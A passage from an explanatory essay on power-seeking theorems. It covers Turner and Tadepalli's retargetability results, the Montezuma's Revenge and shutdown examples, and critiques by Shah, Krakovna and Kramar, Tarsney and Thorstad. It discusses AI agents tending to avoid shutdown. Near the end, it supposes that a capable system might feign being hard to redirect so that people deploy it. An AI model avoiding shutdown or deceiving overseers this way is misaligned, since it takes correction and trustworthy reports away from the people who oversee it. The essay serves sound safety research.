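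Turner's main example was a satisficer, an agent that picks at random among all the plans that are good enough. One might hope that such an agent would be safer than a maximiser, since an AI that only has to make 100 paperclips has less reason to use up the planet on them. Suppose there are three plans, worth 10, 5 and 0, and the satisficer accepts anything worth at least 5. Set A contains one plan, which could stand for shutting down, and set B contains the other two. There are six ways to assign the three values to the plans:

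| Worth of the plan in A | Versions | Satisficer chooses from B | Maximiser chooses from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Half the time | Never |
| 5 | 2 | Half the time | Always |
| 0 | 2 | Always | Always |

The satisficer never favours A. Averaged over the six versions, it chooses from B two thirds of the time, as do the maximiser, an agent that always takes the worst plan, and an agent that ignores the values and picks at random. None of these agents treats a plan differently because of its label, so each chooses all three plans equally often over the six versions, and two of those plans are in B.

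### Redirecting a decision

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) made this into a general theorem. It describes a decision procedure as a function that takes a set of outcomes and a parameter θ and returns the probability that the agent ends up with one of those outcomes. The parameter could be the agent's own goal or the reward function used to train it.

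The procedure is retargetable from A to B if there are n relabellings that meet three conditions whenever θ favours A:

- Each relabelling turns θ into a parameter that favours B.
- The new parameter is one that the procedure is allowed to have.
- Two different relabellings never produce the same new parameter, even when they start from different versions of θ.

It follows that, within every orbit:

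(versions that favour B) ≥ n × (versions that favour A)

The proof works by counting. Suppose k versions in an orbit favour A. Each of the n relabellings turns them into k versions that favour B, and the third condition ensures that these sets don't overlap, so at least n × k versions favour B. In the table, the maximiser favours A in two versions, and n is 2 because A's plan can be swapped with either of the two plans in B. Each swap gives two new versions that favour B, for a total of four.

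The satisficer meets the inequality more weakly, with two versions favouring B, none favouring A and four tied. Turner and Tadepalli write that two thirds of the versions strictly favour B under every rule they tabulate, but by their own figures only one third do for the satisficer. The theorem allows ties, so this slip does not affect it.

The 2021 theorem was the case n = 1, which guarantees only a majority. Turner and his co-authors had conjectured that more options would produce a stronger tendency, and the new paper proved it. In the grid of eleven squares, shutdown can be swapped with each of the ten other squares, so at least ten times as many relabelled goals favour ending up elsewhere as favour shutdown.

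Turner and Tadepalli also prove that the result covers every rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options, as long as B contains n copies of A. One such rule is quantilising, which picks at random from the best few per cent of options. Jessica Taylor had proposed it as a safer alternative to maximising. Turner concluded that any rule based on expected utility is easy to direct towards a bad outcome by giving it the wrong goal, so he did not see maximising too hard as the main danger.

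The theorem doesn't apply to a rule that always takes A's plan, because changing the goal doesn't change what the rule chooses. Turner's realistic example was imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy human behaviour. Such a system is biased towards what people did, and swapping the values of two outcomes isn't enough to redirect it.

### Leaving the first room

To get closer to real training, Turner and Tadepalli considered *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects items. They asked whether an agent would tend to leave the first room.

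Whether the agent tends to survive depends on what it can be redirected towards. At the start it has five possible moves, one of which is to climb down a ladder. If changing the parameter redirects only the choice of first move, the agent will tend not to climb down, even if every other move is fatal. It will tend to survive only if it can be redirected among later outcomes. An agent that presses buttons at random will probably die early, while one that picks a distant destination at random and knows how to get there has to stay alive on the way.

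In the idealised version of the argument, each screen the agent could see after 1,000 steps has its own reward, and the agent steers towards the screen with the highest one. Far more screens lie outside the first room than inside it, so the agent leaves the room under most ways of reassigning the rewards among the screens. Nobody trains game-playing agents with such rewards, so Turner and Tadepalli also considered a simpler reward that gives a fixed number of points for each item the agent holds at the end.

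Swapping the points for a key with the points for a sword produces a reward that a designer could easily have chosen, which is rarely true of the shuffled rewards in the 2021 theorems.

Suppose a learning algorithm can explore the first room, which contains a key, and three more rooms, where it can find a sword. Turner and Tadepalli reason that if training produces an agent that stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, so swapping their values should produce an agent that leaves to get the sword. But they also say that an agent that leaves can finish with both items. A perfect learner would therefore leave whenever both values are positive, and the swap would change the behavior only of a learner that settles for one item.

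The argument assumes that each item has a different positive value, that the algorithm explores far enough to find the sword, and that the trained agent acts on the difference in points. Real algorithms can fail to explore that far. DQN, a deep-learning algorithm from 2015, never leaves the first room under any reward of this kind, so no swap can redirect it to the other rooms. Turner and Tadepalli expected Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, to be far more retargetable, but they based this on semi-formal reasoning about the algorithms, without new training runs.

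Turner had worked through a smaller example of the same problem in 2021. An agent can reach candy, chocolate or a hug in one step, and each goal rewards only one of them. With three actions, a simple learner soon tries them all and settles on the rewarded one, so it ends up with candy for one goal in three. In a second version there are a trillion actions. Two lead to chocolate, and the rest are split evenly between candy and a hug. The learner will almost never find the chocolate, so when chocolate is rewarded, it settles on candy or a hug with equal probability. Averaged over the three goals, it ends up with candy half the time. The three possible outcomes are the same, but the difficulty of finding chocolate has removed the learner's tendency to end up with something other than candy.

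Turner and Tadepalli expected such obstacles to shrink as reinforcement learning improved, because a useful algorithm can train agents for many different tasks. They concluded that sufficiently advanced training would tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world. This conclusion depends on different reward settings giving the trained agent different internal goals, which they called speculation.

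### Which of Shah's reservations remain

The 2022 theorem answers Shah's objection about optimality. It also partly answers his point that real systems don't know their environment in advance, because one can restrict the theorem to the plans an agent knows how to carry out. If the agent's known plans for seeking power include copies of its other known plans, the same counting argument applies.

The theorem still requires symmetry, meaning that set B must contain copies of set A. Pac-Man with a randomly moving ghost does not meet this requirement, whether the player maximises or satisfices. Turner thought the symmetry need not be exact, and asked whether agents would stop trying to stay alive if someone added a little irregular randomness to their world. They probably would not, but the theorem does not prove this.

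Shah's caveat about unlikely goals also remains. Suppose an agent can end a game at any step up to a million, and each possible goal rewards stopping at one particular step. At step 436, continuing is the better choice under nearly all the goals that still offer a reward. But a designer who wants the agent to stop there can reward it for doing so, and the theorem gives no reason to expect this to fail. Turner acknowledged that knowing a lot about the objectives people will specify is one way to avoid his conclusion, but he thought relying on such knowledge was risky.

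### Turner's reassessment

In the January 2023 version of the main paper, Turner and colleagues warned that learned policies are rarely optimal but still expected their key conclusions to extend beyond optimal policies. On 16 May 2023, Turner added a note to his original 2019 post, by then called *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, advising readers against the way of thinking behind the theorems. He described the post as beautiful, "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He put a similar warning on his announcement of the 2021 results.

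His reason came from his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. The theorems treat the reward function as the agent's goal, but much of reinforcement learning uses reward to adjust a neural network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. The trained network need not be trying to get reward.

In the waiting game, for example, training might reward an agent for reaching the chocolate. The agent could learn to value chocolate, or it could learn to wait and then turn left. Either way it earns full reward in training, but if someone then moves the chocolate to the right, only the agent that values chocolate will follow it. So although waiting is optimal for two thirds of reward functions, we can't infer from this what two thirds of trained agents would do in a new situation.

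Turner did not extend this criticism to the 2022 paper, which he thought treated reward more realistically. Reward in that paper can be a setting of the training process, and the paper examines how the trained agent's behaviour changes when someone changes that setting. "Practically irrelevant" also seems too strong for systems that compare plans by scoring them against a fixed objective, because the theorem about expected utilities applies to them directly if the options have the right symmetries. The theorem does not show how far trained networks come to work this way.

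In a more recent essay, Turner argued against the idea that instrumental convergence is a fact about reality that doesn't depend on AI psychology, by which he meant anything that affects how an AI chooses its next action. Rob Bensinger had defended a version of this idea. He asked readers to imagine drawing a plan at random, weighted by length, from all the plans that would achieve something extremely ambitious, such as fast-running emulation of a human brain. He thought carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone.

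Turner replied that this is a claim about most successful plans, whereas instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals. He also argued that choosing a distribution over plans already assumes something about how an AI selects them. An AI averse to lying and an AI that hates people would choose different plans from the same set. The world determines how much less likely a safe plan is to succeed, but an AI might choose it anyway, depending on its psychology. He left open whether training an AI hard for success might produce one that won't accept a lower chance of success. His position is close to Shah's 2019 remark that much would depend on the way powerful AI systems work.

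### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to extend the theory to account for training. They define the training-compatible goal set as the goals consistent with what the agent experienced in training. Under simplifying assumptions, they show that trained agents are still likely to have incentives to seek power.

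A small example shows why training might leave room for this. Suppose training fixes the value of every state an agent visits, but the agent never visits shutdown or two other final states. Goals that differ only in how they value these three states fit the training equally well. If the agent later has to choose among the three, rearranging their values gives other goals that also fit, and shutdown is best in only a third of the arrangements.

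Counting only the goals compatible with training is a better basis for prediction than counting every conceivable goal. The prediction still assumes that the agent has learned one of these goals and acts on it. Training may make some compatible goals much more likely than others, for instance if the agent has learned to defer to people and carries that over to new situations. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the result replaces the idealisation of optimality with one about training compatibility.

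In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney objects that the earlier theorems assume too much about agents' goals and the decisions they face. He doesn't use reinforcement learning. Instead, he represents choices as a finite tree of decisions and chance events, and lets the agent have any utility function over the final outcomes. He finds that power is a convergent instrumental goal in several senses within this framework.

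But Tarsney also proves that no such notion of power can rank every pair of options. In many situations, knowing that power is useful doesn't help predict what an agent will do unless one also knows something about its goals. He thinks such predictions are more reliable for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An option that let an agent bring about any outcome it liked would be at least as good as every other option, whatever its goal. However, he assumes that agents maximise expected utility, so his results don't establish what training produces.

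David Thorstad is more sceptical. His *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) continues the criticism he began in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. He points out that an agent can find power useful without being willing to pursue it by any means. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would want power enough to disempower humanity to get it, which is a much stronger claim than that they would avoid shutdown.

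Thorstad also asks what would happen if designers replaced the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. An agent that enters can move around inside forever but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the 2021 theorem implies that most goals favour entering it, so designers could make AI systems safe by telling them about it. If a sensible agent would treat all the Dreamland states as much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents want. The example is effective against arguments that rely on the count alone, but it may not refute an argument based on how a particular system was trained.

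Thorstad's last objection is to relabelling. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could, in theory, have had these values the other way round. That doesn't mean they could easily have turned out that way, since their upbringing did not assign values at random. Adding more possible crimes would increase the number of bad relabellings without making the person more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, Thorstad argues, an AI system that is good at learning values may be very unlikely to end up with most of the relabelled goals. Shah had made the same basic point in 2021, and Thorstad extends it to how training forms an agent's goals.

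Thorstad himself offers little evidence that AI systems learn human values. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. This suggests that the model can recognise an unacceptable way of reaching a goal, but an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a system would act given the opportunity.

Turner had suggested a more direct test in 2021, which was to train agents in simulated environments on many different reward functions and see how easily a change of reward redirects them. If reasonable changes of reward hardly changed their behavior, any power-seeking they showed would need another explanation. He added that a capable system might pretend to be hard to redirect so that people would deploy it. According to *The Veto Variable*, measurements of power-seeking in the theorems' sense have come from small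 grid environments, and it is still unknown whether frontier systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable.
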